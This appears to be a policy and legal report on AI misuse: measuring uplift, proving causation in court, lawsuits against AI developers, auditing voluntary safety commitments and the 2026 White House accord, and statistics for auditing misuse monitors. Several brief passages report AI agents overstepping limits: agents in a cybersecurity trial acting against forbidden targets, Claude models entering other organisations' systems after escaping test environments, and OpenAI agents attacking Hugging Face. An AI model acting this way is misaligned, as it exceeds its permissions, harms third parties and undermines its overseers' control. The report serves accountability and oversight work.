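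Their definition of "material" was strict. An improvement had to be statistically significant and cover at least 10% of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. On a 0 to 100% scale for the likelihood of success, a model that raised the chance from 2% to 10% would not have qualified, although it would have made success five times as likely. So finding no material uplift in the other three fields doesn't rule out an increase that would matter a great deal if many people tried.

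In cybersecurity, the trial by Yu and colleagues paired 40 participants by experience and let one randomly chosen member of each pair use the AI agent during eight hours of testing. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI found weaknesses on the network's internal machines, which couldn't be reached directly from outside, compared with three of the 20 without it. The agent found no such weaknesses when it worked alone for eight hours, so the success seems to have come from people and the model working together. The participants already knew how to test networks, so the trial doesn't show how much a beginner would gain.

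The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with Reflection AI's model Beam and ten did so with a rival model, Kimi K3. This is a sensible way to test whether releasing Beam would add to the danger from models people already have. The company concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial can't support this because nobody worked without a model. The result also wasn't statistically significant.

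### From extra risk to proof

A study measures uplift as an average across many people, but a court usually has to decide about one victim. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 2% to 3%. Out of 1,000 attempts, 20 would succeed without the model and 30 with it. The model would cause ten extra harms, which may be very serious.

Of the 30 victims, ten would not have been harmed without the model, but nobody can tell which ten. For any one victim, the chance that the model made the difference is therefore one in three. In most civil cases a claimant has to show that their claim is more likely than not to be true, so all 30 would lose if these figures were the only evidence.

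The general rule follows from the same steps. Let p be the chance of success without the model and q the chance with it. Out of N attempts, N × q succeed, and N × p would have succeeded anyway. The share of successes that are due to the model is therefore:

share = (N × q − N × p) / (N × q) = 1 − p / q

This share is above one half only if q is more than twice p, which means the model must more than double the risk. The next table applies the formula to the trials.

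| Case | Success with AI relative to success without | Share due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration, from 2% to 3% | 1.5 | 33% |
| Hong and colleagues, typical laboratory task | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | 30% |
| Zhang and colleagues, correct answers on a computer | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | 76% |
| Yu and colleagues, reaching internal machines | 4.3 (roughly 1.5 to 13) | 77% |

The interval for the cybersecurity trial comes from a simple calculation that doesn't account for the pairing of participants. The interval includes values below two, so even a fourfold difference among 40 people doesn't firmly establish a doubling. Only the study of computer-based problems clearly shows a doubling, and answering a biology question correctly is very different from carrying out an attack.

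How far laboratory results carry over to real harm is a matter of judgement. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the laboratory trial would go with a twofold increase in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If they are right, a laboratory trial would have to show far more than a twofold uplift before a victim of an outbreak could rely on it.

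The rule can also understate a model's effect. It assumes that the model never spoils an attack that would otherwise have succeeded. If bad advice from the model stopped five of the original 20 attackers, the model must have caused 15 of the 30 successes. The rule also treats the number of attempts as fixed, as the trials do. If the model led 500 more people to try, 1,500 attempts at a 3% success rate would produce 45 harms instead of the 20 expected without the model, and the model would account for 56% of them.

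On the other hand, the rule makes it very hard to blame a model for helping an expert. No model can double the chance of success for someone who would succeed 60% of the time without AI.

Responsibility is also harder to assign when rival models give an attacker the same help. Suppose an attacker would succeed 1% of the time with the internet alone and 4% of the time with either of two companies' models. AI would then account for three-quarters of the successes, but each company could argue that without its model the attacker would have used the other one and done just as well. If a court accepted this argument from both companies, it would hold neither responsible.

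Better evidence about an individual case can show whether the model caused that harm, which averages cannot. Logs might show that the fraudster spent a week failing to imitate an estate agent before the model wrote the email, or that he had been sending nearly identical emails for years. Courts could also award partial compensation, so that each of the 30 victims in the illustration recovered a third of their loss. The company would pay for ten harms in total, the number its model caused, but 20 people would receive money for harms the model did not cause.

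### Who is responsible?

Lawyers use the term "factual cause" for the question of whether the harm would have happened anyway. In California, the test is whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, according to a law journal article, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). In most cases, conduct meets this test only if the harm would not have happened without it. But the test can also cover two causes that would each have been enough alone, so it might prevent two rival developers from avoiding liability by blaming each other.

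Courts also ask whether the company could reasonably have foreseen this kind of harm. AI companies would struggle to deny that they foresaw fraud in general, because their usage policies forbid it. They can more plausibly argue that they could not have foreseen a particular crime, as OpenAI has done in the Florida State University case.

The last obstacle is that a criminal, rather than the company, directly harmed the victim. Courts are often reluctant to hold one person liable for another's deliberate crime, unless the risk of that crime is what made the first person's conduct careless. A locksmith who gives a stranger the key to someone's house, for example, can't easily avoid liability by blaming the burglar. A developer that has never heard of the fraudster has a much stronger defense. The house buyer's case would look considerably better if a bank had reported the fraudster's account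 to the developer a month earlier and the developer had left it open.

Responsibility is less clear when an agent acts beyond its instructions. Techdirt reported in August 2026 that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had ruled that a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. It is hard to decide which person that is. In the cybersecurity trial, all 20 people with AI gave the agent its goal and permitted targets at the start. Yu and colleagues still recorded at least one action against a forbidden target for 15 of them, compared with two of the 20 people without AI. If one of those targets had been a hospital, the tester, the developer of the model and the maker of the agent software could each have blamed the others.

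### What courts have decided so far

By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over consumer harm and wrongful death (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). In the main rulings so far, judges have decided whether and where cases can go ahead, but not whether a chatbot caused a death.

The best-known ruling came in May 2025, in a case over a teenager's suicide against Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI chatbots. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reported that Judge Anne Conway let several claims proceed, including wrongful death. At that stage a judge decides only whether the claims could succeed if the allegations are true. The evidence never came to trial because Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle this case and similar ones in three other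 states, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

In April 2026 another federal judge refused OpenAI's request to dismiss or pause a suit against it over a murder-suicide. Courthouse News reported that OpenAI had made the request because a similar case was already under way in a state court. The judge found substantial doubt that the state case would settle the federal one, and did not rule on what ChatGPT had done.

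OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argues that his full chat history supports its position. It says he had shown serious risk factors for several years before using ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. This is an argument about what would have happened without the model. Because many factors influence a suicide, AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* treats causation as a question that courts must answer case by case and that settlements leave open.

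Cases with a separate victim are a better guide to misuse than suicide cases, where the user is also the person who died. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a November 2026 suit alleging that ChatGPT gave a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" to murder her husband. If the logs contain such a plan, the first two questions of attribution would be easy to answer. The court would still have to decide what difference the plan made and whether her own decision relieves OpenAI of responsibility.

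Other defences could end a case before a court reaches causation. A company could argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers what a chatbot writes. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a challenge to this defence in the Florida State University case. Courts also disagree over whether a chatbot is a product. If it is, a company could be strictly liable for a defect, meaning liable even if it wasn't careless. John McGinnis, a law professor quoted by JURIST, warns that strict liability could discourage companies from offering systems that do far more good than harm. Even under strict liability, victims would have to show that the defect caused their loss.

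State governments have found a way to rely less on proving that a model caused a particular person's harm. Eight state attorneys general filed suits against OpenAI on 14 October, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states cite examples of harm, but their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims to the public about the safety of its products. Florida had sued in June, and its attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, according to Rinkerman (2026).

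### What the overall figures leave out

Single cases of misuse are very hard to trace, and totals give only a partial measure of how much misuse occurs. These totals come mainly from company threat reports, databases of news stories and the police, and each source misses a different part of the misuse.

A company's threat report starts from a user account, so the company usually knows which model the person used but often doesn't know what happened next. The reports leave out misuse that the company missed or chose not to publish, as well as people who moved to a rival's model or an open-weight model.

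News databases start from published stories. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* found emerging patterns in synthetic media, privacy, cyberattacks and health. These databases can quickly draw attention to a new kind of harm. But journalists prefer dramatic cases, and the house buyer's loss would probably never reach a newspaper. The count may rise because misuse has increased or because editors have become more interested in AI. Journalists may also repeat a victim's belief that a criminal used AI when they have no way to check it.

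Counting lawsuits gives a very different picture from counting events, because 30 of the roughly 50 lawsuits that Dupré reported are over a single event, Tumbler Ridge.

Police records start with a crime, so they include harms that no company has noticed. But a police force that records the house buyer's loss as payment fraud may have nowhere on its form to record the tool the fraudster used, and many victims never go to the police. Detectives who seize a fraudster's phone may find his conversations with a chatbot, which would be excellent evidence. But detectives solve only some cases, and they probably catch the more careless criminals.

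*Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report by Tanjaya and Pratt for the Partnership on AI, found many of the obstacles to good records that came up in the NIST workshops, as well as a lack of common standards. It recommends that governments plan national monitoring of AI after its release.

A national body could estimate the total number of misuse cases by comparing two incomplete lists. Suppose a developer has identified 200 accounts that fraudsters used, and the police have separately found 50 fraudsters who used the same developer's model. If ten of the 50 are also on the developer's list, the developer found a fifth of the cases known to the police. If it also found a fifth of all cases, there are about 1,000 in total.

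This method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a fraudster more likely to be on the other. In practice, careless fraudsters would tend to appear on both, so the true total would be higher than 1,000. The two organisations would also have to share names, which privacy law may restrict. But even a rough estimate would give a government some idea of how much misuse a developer misses, which it can't learn from the developer's own total of 200.

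## Checking whether a company kept its promise

A developer that reports banning 200 fraudsters hasn't shown that it kept a promise to look for them. It may have found nearly all the fraudsters on its service, or one in fifty. An outsider can check by scoring what the company publishes, asking it to answer a fixed set of questions, or inspecting its records from inside the company.

| Method | What the checker sees | Who chooses the evidence | What a company can still hide |
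|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring public documents | Policies, reports and web pages | The company, when it decides what to publish | Anything it leaves out |
| Structured self-report | Each company's answers to the same questions | The company, when it writes its answers | Poor practice behind a general answer |
| Inside audit | Logs, decisions, staff and working systems | The auditor, if the contract allows it | Records that it has deleted or that another company holds |

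A few researchers can score a whole industry from their desks, but an inside audit covers one company and needs its consent.

### Scoring public documents

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no tests and applies them to all 16 signatories: seven companies from July 2023, eight from that September, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. Each test combines a phrase from the commitments with a rule about the evidence needed to pass. For example, the companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams, which deal with abuse. A company passes that test if its documents identify such a team and show that the team has adequate resources or the authority to act.

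The researchers accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. This is fair in that each company controls its own score, but it also means that no company could lose a point over something a newspaper had exposed.

Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and test and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The whole team then settled the rest. If each scorer passed companies on about 53% of the tests, as the final scores suggest, they would have agreed on about half by chance, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.51. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments. They published every score with its justification, so readers can see why a company passed or failed.

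The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 tests, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

A zero means that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Adobe, for instance, tests its Firefly models by attacking them, but it got a zero for internal red-teaming because its documents didn't make clear which risks the tests covered. A company may also have good reasons not to publish details, since explaining exactly how it protects its model weights could help someone steal them.

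Some passes are equally weak evidence that a company kept its promise. Companies that make no audio or image models automatically passed all four tests on marking such content, which alone gave them 13%, as much as Apple scored in total. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta passed the test on protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

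About eight of the 30 tests, counted generously, relate to misuse after release. They cover bounties for reporting weaknesses, sharing information about risks, listing inappropriate uses, protecting children and empowering the trust and safety team. None of the tests measures whether a company monitors its users or acts against those who break its rules, because no company promised to do that in 2023.

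Fifteen of the 16 companies had listed inappropriate uses. Only Google and Inflection passed the test on trust and safety teams, partly because they had authorised those teams to block malicious actors. OpenAI and Anthropic both failed it. OpenAI's 83% is not a grade for dealing with misuse, and its zero on this test doesn't mean it had no such team, since its threat reports describe what its investigators found.

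Careful scoring can still contain errors. Wang and colleagues report the average score for protecting model weights as 17% in their abstract but 22.9% in their results. The difference matches the three points Palantir received in their detailed score sheet, which the abstract's figure seems to omit.

One proposal is for companies to publish a report, perhaps six months after making a promise, on what they did about each part of it. This could show whether the promise changed anything, but only if the company also describes what it was doing before. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its commitments beside its actions, which helps outsiders find the evidence but doesn't show whether the evidence is good enough.

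The Foundation Model Transparency Index also relies largely on documents, but it measures how much companies disclose, regardless of what they have promised. Wan and colleagues changed many of its 100 indicators for the 2025 edition and added new ones on usage data and monitoring, so the average scores, which fell from 58 to about 41, are not directly comparable. The new edition also added companies such as xAI, which shared the lowest score of 14. Still, some of the fall is real, because the researchers found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to share.

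Scores on the index partly reflect how much effort companies put into reporting. Six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, didn't prepare a report for it, so the researchers collected the information themselves. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, including IBM, which scored 95.

Companies seem more willing to publish their rules on misuse than to publish how people use their models. For the 2024 edition, several explained how they enforce their usage policies, but in 2025 use after release was still among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Anthropic disclosed everything that OpenAI did except two items, one of which was its policy on keeping and deleting data. An auditor would need to know that policy before asking for logs. Even full marks for disclosing enforcement would not show that the enforcement was effective, because a company could earn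 them by openly describing a very weak system.

### Asking every company the same questions

Companies' published documents are hard to compare because they cover different topics. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting framework for the G7 code that was meant to make comparison easier. Companies volunteer to answer its 39 questions, which are grouped into seven sections. The OECD publishes the answers and encourages companies to update them every year. Misuse and use after release, the subjects of Action 2, do not appear in any section heading. The closest match is a section that includes incident management.

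*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution, reviews the 24 reports that organisations had submitted under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) by late November 2025. It also draws on interviews and a survey with 110 responses, more from researchers than from any other group.

The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one mainly discussed its models. Eight wrote mostly as developers, six wrote mostly as deployers, and the rest took another approach. Several marked multiple questions "not applicable", and about a third linked heavily to other documents.

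Two such reports on misuse would be very difficult to compare. A developer might describe the classifiers that check all its traffic, while a deployer might describe how it handles complaints from its own customers. Both could be good answers, but a reader couldn't tell which organisation was better at stopping fraud.

The flexibility helps because the 24 organisations included large cloud companies and three firms with fewer than ten employees, and a rigid form would have suited few of them. Writing the report is also useful even if no outsider reads it, because, as Bogen and colleagues found, it made companies examine how they manage risk.

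Weak verification is a more serious problem for enforcement. The OECD publishes and analyses the reports, but Bogen and colleagues conclude that the framework needs a stronger way to verify them. Even a sincere company can overrate its own compliance. Meta, for example, claimed to have met its 2023 promise on information sharing by publishing documents about its models. A self-report would have recorded that promise as kept, but Wang and colleagues rejected the claim because they counted only information that went beyond public disclosure.

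Ranking the reports might encourage companies to write better ones. But participants objected when researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed a system for ranking or scoring the reports, according to Bogen and colleagues. A company that expects a poor rank can stop submitting, so a voluntary scheme may have to choose between tough comparisons and wide participation.

As a modest improvement, the OECD could ask companies for a few numbers, such as the share of requests a monitor checked last month and how many days usually passed between a serious flag and a decision. A company could still give false figures, but an auditor could later check them against the company's records, which is hardly possible with a sentence about "robust processes".

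### The White House accord of 2026

The most prominent promise to let auditors in is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, as well as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026) that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Amazon and Microsoft, which made the 2023 commitments and run two of the largest cloud businesses, are not among the six companies.

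The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". It also ensures that the models don't hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
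2. An internal team ensures that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees this work and receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors.

The safety accord that Trump and six AI companies signed creates no new regulatory requirements for now, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the accord's measures into law.

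The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force. Ruberry (2026) had reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it. The White House then published two deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The December statement lists SpaceX in place of xAI, which appears among the September signatures.

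Reports differ on how firm the dates are. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) treats them all as firm deadlines and says companies must draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December. But The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. Under that wording, a company whose committee met in March could still claim to have kept its promise because it had aimed for January.

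The date for hiring an auditor is easier to enforce, since a company either has an auditor on 1 January or it doesn't. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The reported terms also don't require the auditors' findings to be published or given to the government, and The News International notes the lack of clear repercussions for a company that doesn't comply.

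Each company hires its own auditor. Companies hire their own financial auditors too, but those auditors work to standards that other people set, and they can lose their licences. An AI company's auditor would assess whether controls work "as intended", meaning as the company intended. A monitor intended to flag only the most blatant one in a million requests could therefore pass the audit while missing nearly all misuse.

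In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. That seems right. The accord gives particular people inside each company a duty to look for failures and report them to the board, which none of the White House or G7 texts of 2023 did.

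### Would the auditors examine misuse by users?

Auditors might examine some of a company's efforts to prevent misuse, depending largely on what it means to monitor a model's "capabilities" during deployment. On a broad reading, this includes watching whether customers use the model to break into networks or design weapons, and an auditor would have to test the classifiers that detect such requests. On a narrow reading, the company only measures what its model can do and whether it behaves as intended.

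The December statement points towards the narrow reading. It describes controls that "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" so that the models don't access systems in unexpected ways, which concerns unauthorised acts by a model rather than misuse by a person. The emphasis is understandable, because three of the six companies had recently disclosed such acts. Mascellino notes that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from test environments. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents.

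The accord doesn't list fraud or covert influence among its areas. Its wording, "areas like", allows an auditor to include them, but an auditor on a fixed fee is unlikely to add work the client didn't ask for. So an auditor could truthfully report that every control was working even if forty accounts were impersonating a bank.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test advanced models, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The body would test models before deployment, when there are no users to misuse them, so this check would also fail to cover misuse after release.

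The companies could solve much of this in the auditors' contracts. A contract could cover misuse by users, specify which dated version of the usage policy applies, and let the auditor choose which records to read. Auditors would sometimes also need access to records held by other companies. An auditor working for Anthropic would need Amazon's permission to read the Claude Fable 5 requests that AWS keeps, and Amazon hasn't signed the accord.

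### Rewriting Action 2 as five tests

An auditor also needs tests that a company can fail. The table gives five tests for a hosted model, which replace Action 2's request to deal with "patterns of misuse". The time limits and percentages are suggestions, and a government could set them differently for small developers.

| Test | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. A monitor checks at least 99.5% of each day's requests, on every route through which the company sells the model. | Daily counts of the requests checked, compared with the counts used for billing |
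| 2. A reviewer decides on every account with a serious flag or an outside complaint within five working days. | The time of each flag, complaint and decision, with the rule applied and the reviewer's reason |
| 3. After confirming misuse by one account, the company searches for linked accounts within ten working days. | What the company searched for, which logs it searched and which accounts it found |
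| 4. The company limits or closes each account that it confirms is abusive within two working days, or records a reason for not doing so. | The decision, and the account's activity afterwards |
| 5. Twice a year, an auditor measures how much misuse the monitor misses, and the company publishes the result. | A random sample of unflagged conversations, and test requests that the auditor sends secretly |

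These tests don't depend on what counts as a pattern. The second test covers a single abusive account, and the third requires the company to look for others like it. Billing records are useful for the first test because a company has a strong reason to count every request it charges for. If it billed for ten million requests and checked nine million, the monitor was off for a tenth of them.

Suppose the bank had complained about all 40 accounts and the developer closed three. Under Action 2, the developer could reply that closing those three was mitigation. Under these tests, an auditor would look up the other 37. The developer would fail the second test for each account that nobody reviewed in time, and the fourth for each account that a reviewer confirmed as abusive but left open without giving a reason. If the bank had named only three accounts, the auditor would check whether the developer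 searched for the rest.

A company could try to pass by raising its threshold for a serious flag until reviewers had almost nothing to do. The fifth test would expose this, because more misuse would turn up among the unflagged conversations. A company could also meet every deadline with reviewers who cleared every account. The auditor could catch this by asking other reviewers to judge a sample of the same accounts without seeing the first decisions.

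The developer of an open-weight model couldn't take most of these tests for private use, but companies that host the model could take all five if they keep the necessary records.

### What 30,000 clean conversations can prove

Suppose an auditor picks 30,000 unflagged conversations at random, reads them all and finds no misuse. At five minutes per conversation, this would take 2,500 hours. The auditor could then say only, with 95% confidence, that misuse makes up less than about 1 in 10,000 of the unflagged conversations.

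Let m be the share of unflagged conversations that are really misuse. The chance that one random conversation is harmless is 1 − m, so the chance that all n conversations in a sample are harmless is:

chance of a clean sample = (1 − m)ⁿ

If m is 1 in 10,000 and n is 30,000, the chance of a clean sample is 0.9999 raised to the power of 30,000, or about 5%. At any higher rate of missed misuse, a clean sample would be even less likely. The auditor can therefore reject rates above 1 in 10,000 and be wrong at most about one time in 20. Lower rates, including zero, remain possible.

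For other sample sizes, setting the chance to 0.05 and solving for m gives a limit very close to 3 / n, an approximation that statisticians call the rule of three. A clean sample of 3,000 conversations gives a limit of 1 in 1,000. A limit of 1 in 100,000 would require a clean sample of 300,000 conversations and about 25,000 hours of reading.

Whether 1 in 10,000 is reassuring depends on how common misuse is. In the earlier illustration, 100 of every million conversations were harmful. The first monitor flagged about 5% of all traffic, leaving about 950,000 of every million conversations unflagged. The table shows how often an auditor would find no harmful conversations in a sample of 30,000 from that service with each of three monitors.

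| Monitor | Harmful conversations missed per million | Chance of a clean sample |
|---|---|---|
| Flags 5% of conversations at random | 95 | 5% |
| Catches half of the misuse | 50 | 21% |
| Catches 93% of the misuse | 7 | 80% |

About one time in five, an auditor who treated a clean sample as a pass would approve the monitor that misses half of all misuse. They would also fail the best monitor one time in five, because the sample contained a single missed case. The auditor should therefore report an estimate with a range rather than a pass or a fail. If the sample contains one case of misuse in 30,000 conversations, the upper limit of that range rises to about 1 in 6,300.

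These figures assume that the reviewers recognise misuse whenever they see it. If they notice only 80% of it, a clean sample supports a limit of only about 1 in 8,000. The sample also doesn't cover conversations the auditor couldn't access, such as those the company has deleted or never stored. Thousands of harmless users would have a stranger read their conversations, so the company should at least remove names and account details first.

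An auditor may be able to find missed misuse with less reading by starting with the unflagged conversations that scored highest. Most monitors give each conversation a score, and missed misuse is probably concentrated just below the threshold for flagging. If five of the seven missed conversations in the last row of the table were among the top-scoring 1% of unflagged conversations, the auditor could find them by reading about 9,500 conversations. The random sample of 30,000 would contain, on average, 0.2 of the seven. The auditor would still need a random sample of the rest, in case the monitor gives a new kind of misuse a very low score.

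The auditor can also test the monitor by secretly sending forbidden requests from ordinary-looking accounts. If the monitor flags 186 of 200 requests, its estimated detection rate is 93%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 89% to 96%. This test takes days rather than months, but it only covers the kinds of misuse the auditor thinks of, and real criminals may be more inventive. The company would have to agree to the test in advance without telling the staff who run the monitor.

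### Why a count of banned accounts proves little

Companies like to publish how many accounts they have banned because the figure is easy to produce and sounds decisive. The next table covers two years at a hypothetical company with 100 million accounts.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Innocent accounts among them | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Abusive accounts on the service, including those banned | 18,000 | 60,000 |
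| Share of abusive accounts banned | 50% | 20% |

The company could announce that bans had risen by half even though it had caught a much smaller share of its abusive users and banned three times as many innocent ones. A fall in bans is just as ambiguous. The company may have stopped looking for abuse, or its filters may have become so good that fraudsters went elsewhere. The count also depends on how many accounts each offender has, since one person with forty accounts adds forty bans.

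The company banned 0.01% of its accounts in the first year and 0.015% in the second. These percentages show how rare bans are, but not what share of abusive accounts the company banned. Calculating that share would require the number of abusive accounts, which nobody knows.

The company can estimate what share of abusive accounts it caught by examining a sample of those that remain. Suppose that at the end of the first year an auditor examines 30,000 of the remaining accounts at random and finds three abusive ones. That suggests about 10,000 abusive accounts among 100 million, with a 95% range of about 2,000 to 29,000. The company correctly banned 9,000, so it caught between 24% and 81% of the total. If the auditor examined 300,000 accounts and found 30 abusive ones, the range would shrink to between 39% and 57%. A government would learn more about whether the company kept its promise from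 even the wider range than from the figure of 10,000 bans. If most of the company's fraudsters use new accounts, it could narrow the range while examining fewer accounts by sampling new ones more heavily.

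## What can make a broken promise costly

Suppose a developer promises to keep a misuse monitor running, and an auditor finds that it did not run for a month. The White House commitments of 2023, the G7 code and the 2026 accord set no penalty for this. Anyone who wants to penalize the developer has to find a law or contract that covers the breach.

| Route | Who can act | What they have to prove | Usual remedy |
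|---|---|---|---|
| Federal consumer law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A misleading claim that matters to reasonable consumers | An order, with fines if the company breaks it |
| California consumer law | The attorney general, some local prosecutors, and people who lost money or property | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Court orders and repayment, plus fines in a prosecutor's case |
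| Contract | The customer | A term, a breach and usually a loss | Compensation, or an end to the contract |
| Government purchasing | The government, or a whistleblower on its behalf | A knowingly false claim for payment | Up to three times the loss, plus penalties |
| Securities law | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | A misleading statement that matters to investors, and in some cases intent | Compensation or fines |
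| California's SB 53 | The attorney general | A false safety statement, or a departure from the company's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | A breach of the Act's duties | Fines, and orders to restrict or withdraw a model |

Legislators wrote only the last two with AI developers in mind. The older laws can still apply to a voluntary promise, but they were meant to protect customers, taxpayers and shareholders, and someone defrauded with the help of an AI model may be none of these.

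### Deception under federal consumer law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under a policy statement that the FTC issued in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. A claim, an omission or some other conduct is likely to mislead.
2. It would mislead a consumer who was acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

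The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone. It also doesn't need a victim who lost money.

A public promise can meet all three conditions. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* that the 2023 commitments had no enforcement terms, but that a company that broke them could still face FTC action because the agency had previously treated broken public promises as deceptive.

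The third condition is the hardest to meet for promises about misuse. A promise to catch fraudsters mainly protects people who never chose the model, such as the house buyer who lost her deposit, but the FTC would have to argue that the promise mattered to customers. It could argue that the small firm behind the estate agents' assistant picked this developer partly for its safeguards. The agency presumes that express claims are material, which helps if the developer advertised its monitoring. The case would be weaker if the developer made the promise to a government and never mentioned it to customers.

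The ban on unfair practices fits the house buyer's case better because it doesn't depend on a promise. The FTC has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. But the agency then has to link the injury to the developer's conduct, and it is difficult to trace a harm to a model.

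The usual remedy for a broken promise has two stages, and the first often costs the company little. In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises. It paid no fine but accepted an order that made later breaches expensive, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken that order.

The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reported that the demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. A deception case would need roughly this material, because it would compare what a company claimed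 in its marketing with what its incident records show it did. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

A subpoena is only an early step toward a possible penalty. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the FTC had been investigating OpenAI under consumer protection law since 2023. Anthropic has told investors that the current investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design, so the process may cost something even if the FTC never files a case.

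The FTC also chooses whom to pursue. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi wrote that the FTC's focus on the company appears to confirm this. The FTC's chairman helps lead the task force that oversees the 2026 accord, so he is well placed to notice a breach. But a company that falls out with the administration may have more to fear from him than one that breaks its word.

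### State prosecutors and private plaintiffs

State attorneys general have gone further than the FTC. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reported on a joint investigation by several states in June. In October, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI over what it had told the public about its products' safety.

California's 16 November suit against OpenAI is the closest to a case about a broken monitoring promise. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances of robust monitoring and secure test environments. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack days later, from Hugging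 Face.

No court has ruled on these claims, which concern a company's own experiments rather than misuse by its customers. But the same argument would easily apply to misuse. If a developer tells the public that it monitors for fraud, and its records show that nobody was monitoring, a prosecutor could call that assurance misleading too.

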